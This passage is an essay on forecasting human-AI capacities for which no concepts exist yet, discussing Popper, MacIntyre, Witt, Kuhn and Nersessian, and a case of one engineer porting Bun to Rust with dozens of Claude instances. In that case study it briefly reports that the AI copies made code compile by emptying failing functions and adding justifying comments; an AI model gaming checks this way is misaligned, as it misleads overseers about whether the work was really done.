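# Forecasting human-AI capacities for which no concepts exist yet

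## What it means to forecast a capacity that has no concept yet

AI forecasters estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide which safeguards to pay for, which laws to write and which skills to teach. For most forecasts, the forecaster lists abilities, such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling any LEGO set, and gives each a date or a probability. This method covers only abilities the forecaster can describe. Some of what people will do with AI systems ten years from now probably can't be described well yet, because nobody has formed the necessary concepts.

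Philosophers, statisticians and corporate planners all faced some form of this difficulty before it arose with AI, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from their work.

### Capacities and concepts

A capacity is something that a person, a machine or the two together can reliably do under stated conditions, even if no one has tried it yet. One lucky success does not establish a capacity.

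AI researchers usually call the machine's part of a human-AI capacity a "capability", often loosely. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found that researchers tended to credit a model with a capability when it did well on tasks that supposedly required it, without rigorously defining the capability. One remedy in the review is to write $f|_A \approx g$, meaning that the model f behaves approximately like the function g, such as addition, over the set of inputs A.

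*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a statistical version. Take a range of questions Q, a range of ways to prompt the model $P_M$, and a metric $m_\psi$ that scores how the model M behaves. The capability ψ is present if the average score clears a baseline τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[m_\psi(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau,$$

and small rewordings do not destroy the result. The same paper separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can draw out, from absent ones, which need further training. In a similar spirit, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test conditions. A single failed item proves little, since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer can cause it.

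Each of these definitions requires a person to specify something before measuring starts, whether the function g, the metric, or the conditions that count as similar. To specify a test of addition, a person needs the concept of addition. A model can therefore have a latent ability that nobody tests, simply because nobody could have specified what to score.

A person has a concept if they can pick out a kind of thing and reason about it, even without a word for it. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, divides language into the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Its example of a concept without symbols is a man who lets a door swing shut, suddenly pictures the person behind him with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and flings an arm back to catch the door. He can do this without thinking of any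 words.

Engelbart cited the linguist Benjamin Whorf and others, who held that people without words for a concept find it hard to express and so tend to learn little about it. He also gave the counterargument that a language adapts once its speakers need a concept often enough. He leaned towards Whorf's view, but his evidence was thin. In his only experiment, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that he wrote more slowly.

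### Why the parts do not give the whole

A human-AI system is one or more people and AI systems working on a task together, judged by what they achieve jointly. Engelbart called the general case the "H-LAM/T system", meaning a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. He attributed capability to the whole system. Some steps of a task happen inside the person, others happen inside the machine, and most of the interesting ones combine the two. He called the higher-level ability to use the right step at the right moment the executive capability, and he thought the whole method of work lay in it.

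Engelbart used an imagined writing machine to show why new human-machine capacities are hard to predict. It works like an ordinary typewriter, but its operator can also sweep a stylus over printed lines to have the machine type them again. Taken alone, this feature makes copying slightly easier. But it also lets the writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which changes how he drafts. The new way of drafting lets him keep more elaborate files, which in turn help him take on more complicated problems. It also gives a use to lower-level abilities that had none before. A complete list of the typist's skills and the machine's functions would not have shown what the two could do together. Engelbart thought that no existing theory could evaluate such a system as a whole, and that improving such a system would require experiments.

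### Three ways for a concept to be missing

To distinguish the cases, we can give a forecaster a description of a future capacity and see whether she can tell which new examples fit it.

A capacity is describable without a name if readers can understand it from a description alone. For example, readers in 1962 could follow every sentence about Engelbart's writing machine, which readers today will recognise as cutting and pasting on a word processor.

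Sometimes a forecaster lacks a learnable concept: she cannot understand a description of the capacity, but could after examples or lessons. A pupil who has never studied functions cannot understand the definition of a derivative, but can after a few years of school. Engelbart similarly argued that people learn skills in small steps, each building on earlier ones, so someone raised in a place without cars cannot immediately drive through traffic but can train for it. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre both argued, however, that a forecaster cannot supply the missing concept herself ahead of time.

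The concept may also be one that no teaching could convey. Nobody can give an example, because an example that the reader understood would show that the concept could be learned. Whether any such concepts exist is an open question.

A long description and a short course of lessons differ in degree. The difference still matters in practice, because a forecaster can publish a long description today, but a missing concept has to be developed first.

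### What a forecaster could have said in 2019

Suppose a forecaster in the autumn of 2019 had wanted to say something about people working with AI in 2026. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers, most of whom they had surveyed that September and October. The researchers gave even odds that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, and that "human-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2060. The survey defined this as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A 2016 survey had asked about "unaided machines". Neither definition of machine intelligence covers what a person and a machine might achieve together.

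The practice that would matter most for such joint work already existed. In 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* described GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to continue text) built by researchers at OpenAI. To get it to translate, they gave it pairs of sentences in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then an English sentence followed by an equals sign, and let it continue the text.

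The next year, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the process "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A footnote explained that people had sometimes called it "zero-shot transfer", a confusing label because the method often does supply examples. The paper presented GPT-3, a far larger model than GPT-2, and tested it without retraining it for any task. GPT-3 received an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, it scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, while GPT-2 had scored 55. The paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. A year later, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) still called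 the ability surprising, and proposed that the model infers a hidden concept which the examples share.

In 2019, someone could have described in-context learning in one sentence without having a name for it, by saying that a person types a few worked examples and the program does the next one. Predicting what people would build on it would have been much harder.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Porting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

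Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the results. He tried the procedure on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. The work ran in about 50 "dynamic workflows". In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote code, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were running. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner spent most of his time reading the output and having the workflows changed. At one point, the copies were getting code to compile by emptying the functions that failed and adding long comments explaining why. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, rather than repairing the functions himself,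 and a few hours later the problem had gone.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody ran the three-engineer comparison. The port also broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. There is some outside evidence that the result is in real use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his computer and found the unreleased version of Bun in it, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. The capacity depends on a condition that many projects would fail to meet. Bun had a huge set of automatic tests written in a third language, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one.

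Measurements of AI agents working alone gave little hint of this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Part of the gap between that and Sumner's person-years must be due to a better model, since he had a version of Claude that was not yet public. We can't tell from his report how much is due to the loops, the reviewers and the tests.

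### What the vocabulary of 2019 could hold

A forecaster in 2019 could easily have asked about the outcome: "Before the end of 2026, will one engineer, using software that writes code, convert a program of more than 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under a month?" This is a forecast question, a question about the future precise enough to be given a probability and, later, an answer. It needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging the answer. The criterion must settle whether every old test has to pass, whether the engineer may delete any, and whether 19 later faults would count against the conversion. Dates need care as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that if an event happens on 14 July and the date in the question was 7 July, a forecaster who thought it likely gets a bad score for what most people would call a near miss.

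Sumner's way of working would have been harder to picture in 2019. Engineers already knew words such as "loop", "review" and "test". Anyone who had worked on a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, would also have known the principle of repairing whatever produces the code rather than the code itself. But that engineer would have pictured a generator made of rules that somebody had programmed. In Sumner's loops, the writer and its hostile reviewer are the same model given different text, and a plain English sentence changes how dozens of these writers and reviewers behave. To see why anyone would organise work this way, the engineer would have needed the idea that a general model takes on a task from its context, which in 2019 was a trick with French sentences in a single paper. An hour of demonstrations would probably have been enough to teach that idea,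 so it counts as a learnable concept, and nothing in the port suggests a concept out of reach.

This reconstruction benefits from hindsight. Describing the thing in 2019 words is easy once it exists, but the forecaster would have had to choose that description from an enormous number of equally grammatical ones, most of which describe things that never happened.

She could also have written a scenario, which describes one possible future, usually without probabilities. Scenarios are set beside contrasting ones to change how decision-makers see their situation. Bengio and colleagues drew on OECD scenarios as well as forecasts, and treated it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Because these possibilities are described in terms of pace, readers can understand them without knowing what new ways of working will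 appear, but won't learn about any of those new ways from them.

### Wrong numbers and missing questions

When the 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to write a bestselling novel, researchers gave 2059 as the even-odds date. Three years later the date was 2034. At least one of those answers is badly off, but forecasters are used to errors of this kind. Because the question already existed, people could revise the date when they noticed language models improving, and somebody will eventually be able to score the answers.

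Forecasters cannot update an estimate for a question nobody has asked. A researcher who correctly forecast every milestone of 2019 could have reached May 2026 without ever considering how long one person would need to rewrite a large program in another language. A catch-all entry for "something not on this list" would have allowed for the event without identifying it. Software developers also had a good reason not to ask. After the port, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, remarked that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. Until very recently, Sumner had also thought that a project like his could choose its language only once, and anyone who believed that had no reason to ask how many days a change would take.

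## Whether new concepts can be predicted at all

A forecaster in 2019 could have asked how long one engineer would need to convert a large program, because she had every concept the question required. A forecaster who lacks a concept cannot ask questions that depend on it. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre both argued that she cannot solve this by thinking harder, because forming the concept in order to predict it would already be discovering it. Their arguments permanently rule out some forecasts, but fewer than it first appears, and they leave room for several kinds that governments and companies would find useful.

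### Popper's argument

Popper, a philosopher of science born in Vienna, published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his word for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and use them to foretell its course. Marx's theory was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's preface, where it has five steps:

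1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misguided, and historicism collapses.

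The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow resources and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Popper's reason for it was that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof, and said he had given a formal proof elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* derives the premise from the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can scientifically predict what it will know later.

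The premise does not require indeterminism, although McDonough connects it to Popper's indeterminist view that the world is more like a cloud, which keeps changing shape, than a clock, which runs in a dependable order. Even in a deterministic world, it would be a contradiction for a society to work out in 2026 a theorem that it will work out for the first time in 2030.

A little logic shows how far this goes. Write $K_0$ for "people know today" and $K_1$ for "people know tomorrow", and let p be what somebody discovers tomorrow. Nobody can know something false, so $K_1 p$ implies p. Anyone who knows today that people will know p tomorrow, and who can follow that implication, therefore already knows p:

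$$K_0(K_1 p) \;\Rightarrow\; K_0\, p.$$

So p was not tomorrow's discovery after all. Now suppose the forecaster claims only that people will know some answer to a question Q:

$$K_0\big(\exists p \in \text{answers}(Q):\; K_1 p\big) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists p \in \text{answers}(Q):\; K_0\, p.$$

A doctor who has sent off a blood sample knows that the result will arrive on Thursday, but not what it will be. Popper's premise rules out only her knowing the result early, so she can still expect one.

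The premise is also about what people can know, and forecasters rarely claim to know what will happen. A physicist may think a hypothesis is 70% likely to be true and expect next year's experiment to confirm it. If it does, she will have stated what was discovered a year ahead. Dmitri Mendeleev similarly described several chemical elements before they were discovered. The physicist could make her prediction only because she already had the concepts to state the hypothesis.

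Popper's third step goes further than the two premises allow. Knowledge can influence history strongly without influencing every part of it. Whatever people discover in the next twenty years, the number of eighty-year-olds in 2046 cannot exceed the number of sixty-year-olds alive in 2026. Popper himself wrote, immediately after stating the argument, that it did not refute every kind of social prediction, and he gave the example of economic theories that predict certain developments under certain conditions.

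Popper called a prediction conditional if it has the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place." An unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, adds the claim that X does take place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that long-term unconditional predictions work only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. Modern society does not meet these conditions.

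He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The warning applies to AI forecasters, who often extend rising test scores into the future. Read literally, it rules out any prediction from an unexplained trend. That seems too strict for a forecaster who only gives probabilities, because a trend that has held for ten years is some evidence about the eleventh. The forecaster still needs to say what would change the trend.

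### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave his version in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), where he attacked the claim that social scientists and managers can predict human affairs. He imagined a conversation in the Old Stone Age in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

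The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists "radical conceptual innovation" among MacIntyre's four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs. Two others are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions and that social life resembles a game in which each player reacts to the rest.

Unlike Popper's argument, MacIntyre's also applies to guesses. A physicist can assign a 70% probability to a hypothesis before she knows whether it is true. But someone in the Stone Age can't assign even a 1% probability to the invention of the wheel until he can say what a wheel is, and by then the concept exists. MacIntyre's argument is therefore more damaging to forecasts about missing concepts.

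MacIntyre's argument still leaves a good deal to predict. Once someone predicting the wheel has described it, nobody else can be the first to think of it, but nobody has yet built one, found out whether it breaks under a load, or taught the neighbours to make it. "Somebody in this valley will move stones on wheels within ten years" is a real forecast that could easily turn out false. Douglas Engelbart similarly described his writing machine in 1962, years before ordinary typists had anything like it, and his description alone did not give anyone the capacity. MacIntyre's argument matters most when an idea is hard to come up with but easy to carry out.

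The man could also have made a less detailed prediction, such as that within ten years one person would be able to move a stone that then took ten. He could have said this without mentioning wheels or inventing anything, and a sledge, log rollers or a team of oxen might have made it true. Forecasters can always give up some detail to be safer. "Between 15 and 35 feet tall" is less useful than "around 25 feet tall", but more likely to be right. When a concept is missing, the forecaster has to give up only the details that can't be expressed without it.

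Before *After Virtue*, MacIntyre defended a broader position in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). He argued that scientific explanation requires a type of predictability that the subject matter of the social sciences doesn't have, so attempts to explain it scientifically must fail. Morrison (1972) rejected this argument in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* and pointed out that it would mean there could never be any social science.

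The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of the paper but thought it had the wrong starting point. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), he argued that the case does not need unpredictability as a premise, and that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help make those events what they are.

Taylor's point fits the Bun case fairly well. Developers who no longer expect to be locked into one programming language may choose differently at the start of a project. A forecaster who misses the new idea will also misjudge how people behave once they have it. Publishing a forecast can also change behavior. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx's account of the faults in capitalism and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

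### What people can say about novelty beforehand

A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. If she could predict those moves, she would play them herself. The comparison makes forecasting research look a little easier than it is, because chess has fixed rules, a complete list of legal moves and an agreed definition of winning, and research has none of these.

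In *Propositions about novelty* (2009), the economist Ulrich Witt tries to specify which statements about novelty remain possible in research and business. He divides the making of a new idea into a generative operation, which combines existing elements, and an interpretative operation, which makes sense of the combination.

In his example, someone associates kiosks with convenience goods and late opening hours, and petrol stations with petrol and late opening hours. Because both stay open late, the person might think to swap what they sell, which gives a petrol station that sells groceries or a kiosk that sells petrol. In the 1960s, American chains such as 7-Eleven began selling petrol, and European petrol stations began selling convenience goods about a decade later.

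A computer could easily do this recombination, but making sense of the results is harder. Witt recalls the machine in *Gulliver's Travels* on which forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle every word of their language. The machine can produce combinations without limit but can't interpret them, so after each turn thirty-six of the pupils look for phrases that might belong to a sentence and dictate these to the other four.

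Witt then distinguishes only three grades of novelty that an event can have before it happens. Novelty is minimal when people know what the generative operation can produce and what each result would mean. A lottery that draws 6 balls from 49 meets both conditions, so each possible result has a probability of 1 in 13,983,816. Novelty is maximal when people know neither what the operation can produce nor what the results would mean. All other cases fall in between, and Witt holds that nobody can rank them by novelty. He concludes that novelty can be turned into ordinary probability if and only if it is minimal.

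Witt's example from biology is more useful for forecasting. The statistician Sandy Zabell worked out the probability that the next organism a biologist examines will belong to a new species. Both outcomes, "known species" and "new species", are clear in advance, so Witt counts the novelty as minimal. If the biologist wants to predict the properties of the new species, she doesn't know what the possible outcomes are, and Witt thinks she can't construct a probability.

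The organism is the same in both cases and only the question differs. Witt's grade of novelty therefore applies to the forecaster's question, and she can often choose a better question. He also misplaces the boundary between what can and can't be predicted. The biologist can give a probability that the new species will be an insect or weigh less than a gram, because she already has those concepts. The only properties she can't forecast are those nobody has thought of.

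Another of Witt's examples counts against his "only if". The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, subtracts 1 if the result is above 1, and repeats. Two starting numbers that differ by a millionth will be about half the interval apart after 19 rounds, so a tiny error in measuring the start soon spoils the forecast. Witt classes this as a case with no basis for a probability model, because nobody can work out distant results without running the process. But the possible results are all known, since they lie between 0 and 1. For almost every starting number, in the long run half of the results fall in the lower half of the interval. Mathematicians can therefore give good probabilities for the results even though they can't predict them individually.

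Witt also wrote that only a human mind can carry out the interpretative operation. Language models have made this doubtful, because GPT-3's in-context learning already looks like at least a simple kind of interpretation. Witt allowed that interpretation might be automated, but noted that even then the result would take time to produce.

### When running the process counts as predicting it

If a result takes time to work out, perhaps a fast computer can work it out before it happens. The philosopher Simon Lohse defends predictions of this kind in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (2024), where he discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, two types of people live on a grid, and each person dislikes having too many neighbours of the other type, say more than 70%. Although they are fairly tolerant, from a random start they end up in separate neighbourhoods, each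 with only one type. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can run the model faster than a real town changes.

Some philosophers deny that this is prediction, because the computer has to go through every step. Lohse replies that their rule would disqualify much of what scientists ordinarily call prediction. He also rejects three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, which appeal to the hidden internal history of organisations, to chaos, and to a supposed gap between laws about individuals and laws about societies. The prediction he defends is rough, and he notes that nobody in the debate expects social science to predict exactly what an organisation will do on a given day.

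Simulation does not avoid MacIntyre's argument, however. Suppose a company simulates ten years of work by a thousand researchers in a week. If one of the simulated researchers forms a new concept, that concept has been invented early rather than predicted. The company could also use the simulation to predict how often new concepts will appear in the real world, or how much researchers' productivity will rise, but these predictions would be only as accurate as the simulation. Similarly, a company that runs a trial in which people work with an unreleased AI system may discover a new way of working before the public does, but it will not have predicted it.

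### Time, field, effect and probability

Neither philosopher gives a reason why a forecaster could not predict when a discovery will happen, if she can say what would count as that discovery. But such predictions can be unreliable even when the concept is familiar. Machine-learning researchers moved their predicted date for an AI-written bestseller by 25 years between two surveys.

Predicting the field of a discovery is also possible but risky. Witt describes the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger, whom Augustus the Strong of Saxony imprisoned in 1703 because people believed he could make gold. The court gave him a laboratory in Meissen, and six years later he had found out how to make white porcelain. Someone at court could have correctly predicted that a valuable discovery would come from the laboratory and still been wrong to expect gold.

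The story also shows that a concept may be missing in only one place. Chinese potters had been making white porcelain for centuries, so a visitor from China could have told the court exactly what Böttger might find. Witt distinguishes what is new to particular people from what is new to everyone, and someone who already knows a thing that is new to others can make informed guesses about how they will react to it. The wheel argument applies only to what is new to everyone. Some of the ways of working with AI that will surprise most people in 2028 may already be familiar to a few engineers, and an outsider who wants to forecast them could start by asking those engineers for lessons.

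A forecaster can specify effects in the way that Witt describes people approaching technical problems. They list the features a solution should have before they know what it is, then check later whether a new idea has them. A merchant in 1700 could have specified a ship that crossed the Atlantic in under a week, even with no concept of a steam turbine. He could not have specified good mobile-phone reception in mid-ocean, because he had no concept of a mobile phone. Effects that people can already describe, such as costs, deaths, hours worked or lines of code converted, suit forecasting better than effects that people will learn to care about only through the new practice.

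Estimating a probability requires a class of comparable cases. If, in each of the last ten years, researchers in some field have published a method that nobody foresaw, they will probably publish another next year, and a forecaster can say so without describing it. The probability depends on what she counts as a new method and on whether next year will resemble the last ten, so Popper's warning about trends applies here too.

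Forecasts made only from existing ideas may also be biased. The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, warned in a talk that they can underestimate progress. A forum post, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, points out that he seems to make such forecasts himself later in the talk, when he makes detailed predictions from current technological ideas. This is hard to avoid, since nobody has any other ideas to use. Such forecasts may sometimes overestimate progress too, because new knowledge sometimes shows that a planned machine cannot work.

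### Kauffman's unlistable possibilities

MacIntyre holds that nobody can state a radically new concept before it exists. Stuart Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, who work on the theory of biology, make the stronger claim that nobody can even list the possible functions that could arise in the future.

Their example is a screwdriver. People can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They argue that no procedure could generate all of its uses, because the uses have no fixed number or natural order, and because each depends on what else is around. Nobody could have listed opening a tin of paint as a use before tins of paint existed. They say the same of evolution, in which an organ that does one job can turn out to do another in new surroundings. If they are right, this is a problem for probability, which ordinarily starts with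 a complete set of possible outcomes.

One reply is that listing uses is too easy to be the obstacle. A computer could in principle print every English text of up to a thousand words, and the printout would include every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe at that length in today's vocabulary. It would be useless, because no reader could find the true and interesting entries among the nonsense. On this view, Kauffman's claim is better understood as a claim about recognising real uses in advance.

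Whether the printout would be complete depends on where concepts come from. According to Witt, people build new concepts out of older ones and then give the combination a short name, so a writer could always expand the name into older words. If all concepts form this way, every future capacity can be described in existing words, however long the description. But Witt also says that new concepts can come from new sensory experience, such as the flavour of an untasted fruit. Someone who has never tasted the fruit can read a description of any length and still not know the flavour. If understanding some future capacity requires an experience that nobody has had yet, the printout would be incomplete.

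Another reply is that a forecaster can cover every possibility by adding a catch-all for "some other use", but she still needs some basis for assigning it a probability.

A forecaster can also rule things out. Nobody can list everything people will do with a screwdriver, but none of it will create energy from nothing. AI systems have similar limits, since whatever people learn to do with a model will have to run on the electricity and chips available.

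Kauffman's argument does count against any claim that a list of uses is complete. If a company tested a model on every use its staff could think of, it would still learn little about uses that depend on tools, customers or other models that don't exist yet, and more tests of the same sort wouldn't change this. A human-AI capacity depends on the person and the surroundings as well as the machine, so its list of uses is at least as open-ended as the screwdriver's.

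### Which forecasts the arguments exclude

In the table, "open" means that none of these arguments forbids the forecast. An open forecast may still be a bad one.

| Forecast | Describable without a name | Learnable concept | Concept out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something new will appear in a given field | Open | Open | Open, though today's forecasters could not grasp what had appeared |
| A result stated in today's words will occur by a given date | Open | Open | Open |
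| The probability that something new will appear | Open, given comparable past cases | Open, given comparable past cases | Open only for effects that today's forecasters can recognise and count |
| What the new capacity is, or how it works | Open as a guess; whether anyone will achieve it remains to be seen | Excluded until somebody forms the concept; open to anyone who already has it | Excluded for today's forecasters |
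| Certain knowledge today of what people will first discover later | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A complete list of future capacities | Possible as a list of sentences, but nobody could pick out the real capacities | Excluded if Kauffman and his colleagues are right | Excluded |

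## What earlier changes of concepts show

Popper and MacIntyre argued from what it means to have a new concept. Another approach is to compare concepts that did appear with what people wrote beforehand. Chemists predicted the atomic weights of some undiscovered elements to within a few per cent but missed a whole family of others. Early computer scientists described several machines that people now use, but expected people and machines to divide the work differently than they do now.

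### Redrawing a classification

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that the largest changes in science do more than add new words; they also change the meanings of existing ones. If he was right, a forecaster lacks some of the words she needs, and what she writes in the words she has may not keep its meaning. Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* described successive theories as "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common measure. He spent much of his later career turning this into a more exact claim about one class of words.

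Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, calls these words kind terms. They are mostly nouns that sort things into kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Kuhn holds that two kinds can share members only if one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". For any two kinds A and B,

$$A \cap B = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad A \subseteq B \quad \text{or} \quad B \subseteq A.$$

He calls this the no-overlap principle. It means that people who come across a duck-billed platypus may have to redraw part of their classification of animals, not just add a word for it.

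His example from astronomy is the word "planet". Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre, counted seven planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus's followers dropped the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth, which gave them six planets, all circling the Sun. The two lists share five bodies, but neither contains the other, so a single language can't use both as kinds. A Ptolemaic astronomer could not state the Copernican claim that planets travel around the Sun, because he counted the Sun as a planet and the sentence would imply that the Sun travels around itself.

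If someone in 1500 had asked an expert how many planets astronomers would recognise in 1700, the expert might have given odds on seven, eight or nine. The answer was six, because astronomers had stopped counting the Sun and Moon as planets and started counting the Earth.

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn accepts that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort, understand anything said in another. She does so by learning the second language, but may still be unable to translate it into the first. The concepts behind a scientific revolution can therefore be learned, even if no short description in the old vocabulary captures them.

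Kuhn's main example is how students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's physics. They begin with everyday words for objects, places and times, and some mathematics. Teachers then show them situations and describe these using the new terms, with few definitions. Many students arrive believing that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it going and a falling stone does not, whereas in Newton's physics a force acts on both. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice over a sheet of glass to show what motion without a force would look like. The law $F = ma$ describes how bodies move, and it also gives students a way to measure mass, since a known force accelerates a body of twice the mass half as much. Students therefore have to learn the word "mass" and the law together.

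Researchers have since taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero in a similar way, by showing them positions. On Kuhn's account, the imagined printout of every possible English text would include no accurate one-line definition of Newton's "mass" in the vocabulary of 1600, but it would include a textbook that could teach the concept.

Learning the terms may not be enough. Bird (2012) argues in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* that an account based on concepts alone leaves out much of what changes in a revolution. Scientists train on model solutions until certain inferences become automatic. A follower of Aristotle who sees an object moving infers that something is causing the motion, while a follower of Newton infers a cause only when the motion changes. In the same way, most programmers would understand why Jarred Sumner corrected his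 reviewers' instructions rather than the code, but many would still start repairing the code.

### How scientists build a concept

Kuhn's picture can make a new concept seem to come from nowhere. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian thinks this is because he compared only the beginning and the end of a change. In *How Do Scientists Think?* (2024), she points out that physicists trained in Newton's tradition had to develop the theory of the electromagnetic field before physics could get from Newton's idea of mass to Einstein's. Their notebooks and letters show them reasoning their way to that theory over decades.

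Michael Faraday hung a magnetised needle near a wire carrying a current, and the needle seemed to move back and forth. He sketched its positions in the margins of his diary and altered the sketches as he went, which led him to hypothesise that the needle was rotating around the wire. This helped him form the idea of a field, in which forces act through the space around a body, and contributed to the first electric motor.

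James Clerk Maxwell later looked for the mathematics of the field. No existing system was similar enough to copy, so he built one on paper. He started with the mechanics of continuous materials and pictured space as full of vortices. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other, so he put small idle wheels between them, as in machinery. Each version of the model had to fit what experiments had shown about electricity and magnetism. From this hybrid model Maxwell obtained a unified set of equations, which physicists kept after they abandoned the vortices and wheels, and the hypothesis that light is an electromagnetic phenomenon.

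*The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science* (Nersessian, 2002) describes how several methods combine in work like Maxwell's. An analogy supplies constraints from another field. A drawing lets the scientist get around limits in the existing vocabulary. In a thought experiment, the scientist runs the model in her mind and sees what follows. All of these rely on what Nersessian calls generic abstraction. A physicist can draw only a particular spring, but by ignoring its length and number of coils, she can reason about everything that oscillates in the same way. Newton did this when he imagined a cannon on a high mountain firing balls at greater and greater speeds until one circled the Earth. By ignoring what the ball and the Moon were made of, he could treat their motions as one problem.

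Some critics of a related account of how children learn concepts call it circular, because a child who builds a concept out of ones she has must in some sense have had it already. This is close to MacIntyre's point about the wheel. De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, respond to the charge using Nersessian's hybrid models. Maxwell's case suggests why that could work. His concept of the field was in neither the mechanics nor the electrical experiments he combined, so he did not need to have it beforehand.

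Forecasters can sometimes predict what a new concept will be built from, but predicting the concept itself is harder. In the 1850s, a well-informed physicist could have predicted that somebody would try to explain electricity and magnetism with ideas from mechanics. To predict the result, the physicist would have had to do Maxwell's work, and Nersessian says there is no recipe for building such models and no guarantee that they will succeed. The nearest thing to advance notice of a new concept is often an unfinished model in somebody's notebook.

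### Mendeleev's gaps

Forecasters do much better when an existing scheme has a gap. In 1869, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a table that ordered the known elements by atomic weight and lined up those with similar properties. Where no known element fitted, he left a gap and predicted what would fill it.

Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, set out the method that Mendeleev gave in his textbook. To estimate a property of an element, he took the average of its four neighbours in the table:

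$$x \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(x_{\text{above}} + x_{\text{below}} + x_{\text{left}} + x_{\text{right}}\right).$$

Mendeleev estimated an element's atomic weight by averaging those of its neighbours in the periodic table. He tested this on selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew to be about 79. Its neighbours are sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), and their atomic weights average 78.6.

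One gap in Mendeleev's periodic table lay below aluminium, and he named the missing element eka-aluminium. In 1875, the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which filled the gap.

| Property | Mendeleev's forecast for eka-aluminium | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 in 1869, later about 69 | 69.35 at the time of discovery |
| Density compared with water | About 6 | About 5.9 |
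| Atomic volume | 11.5 | About 11.8 |
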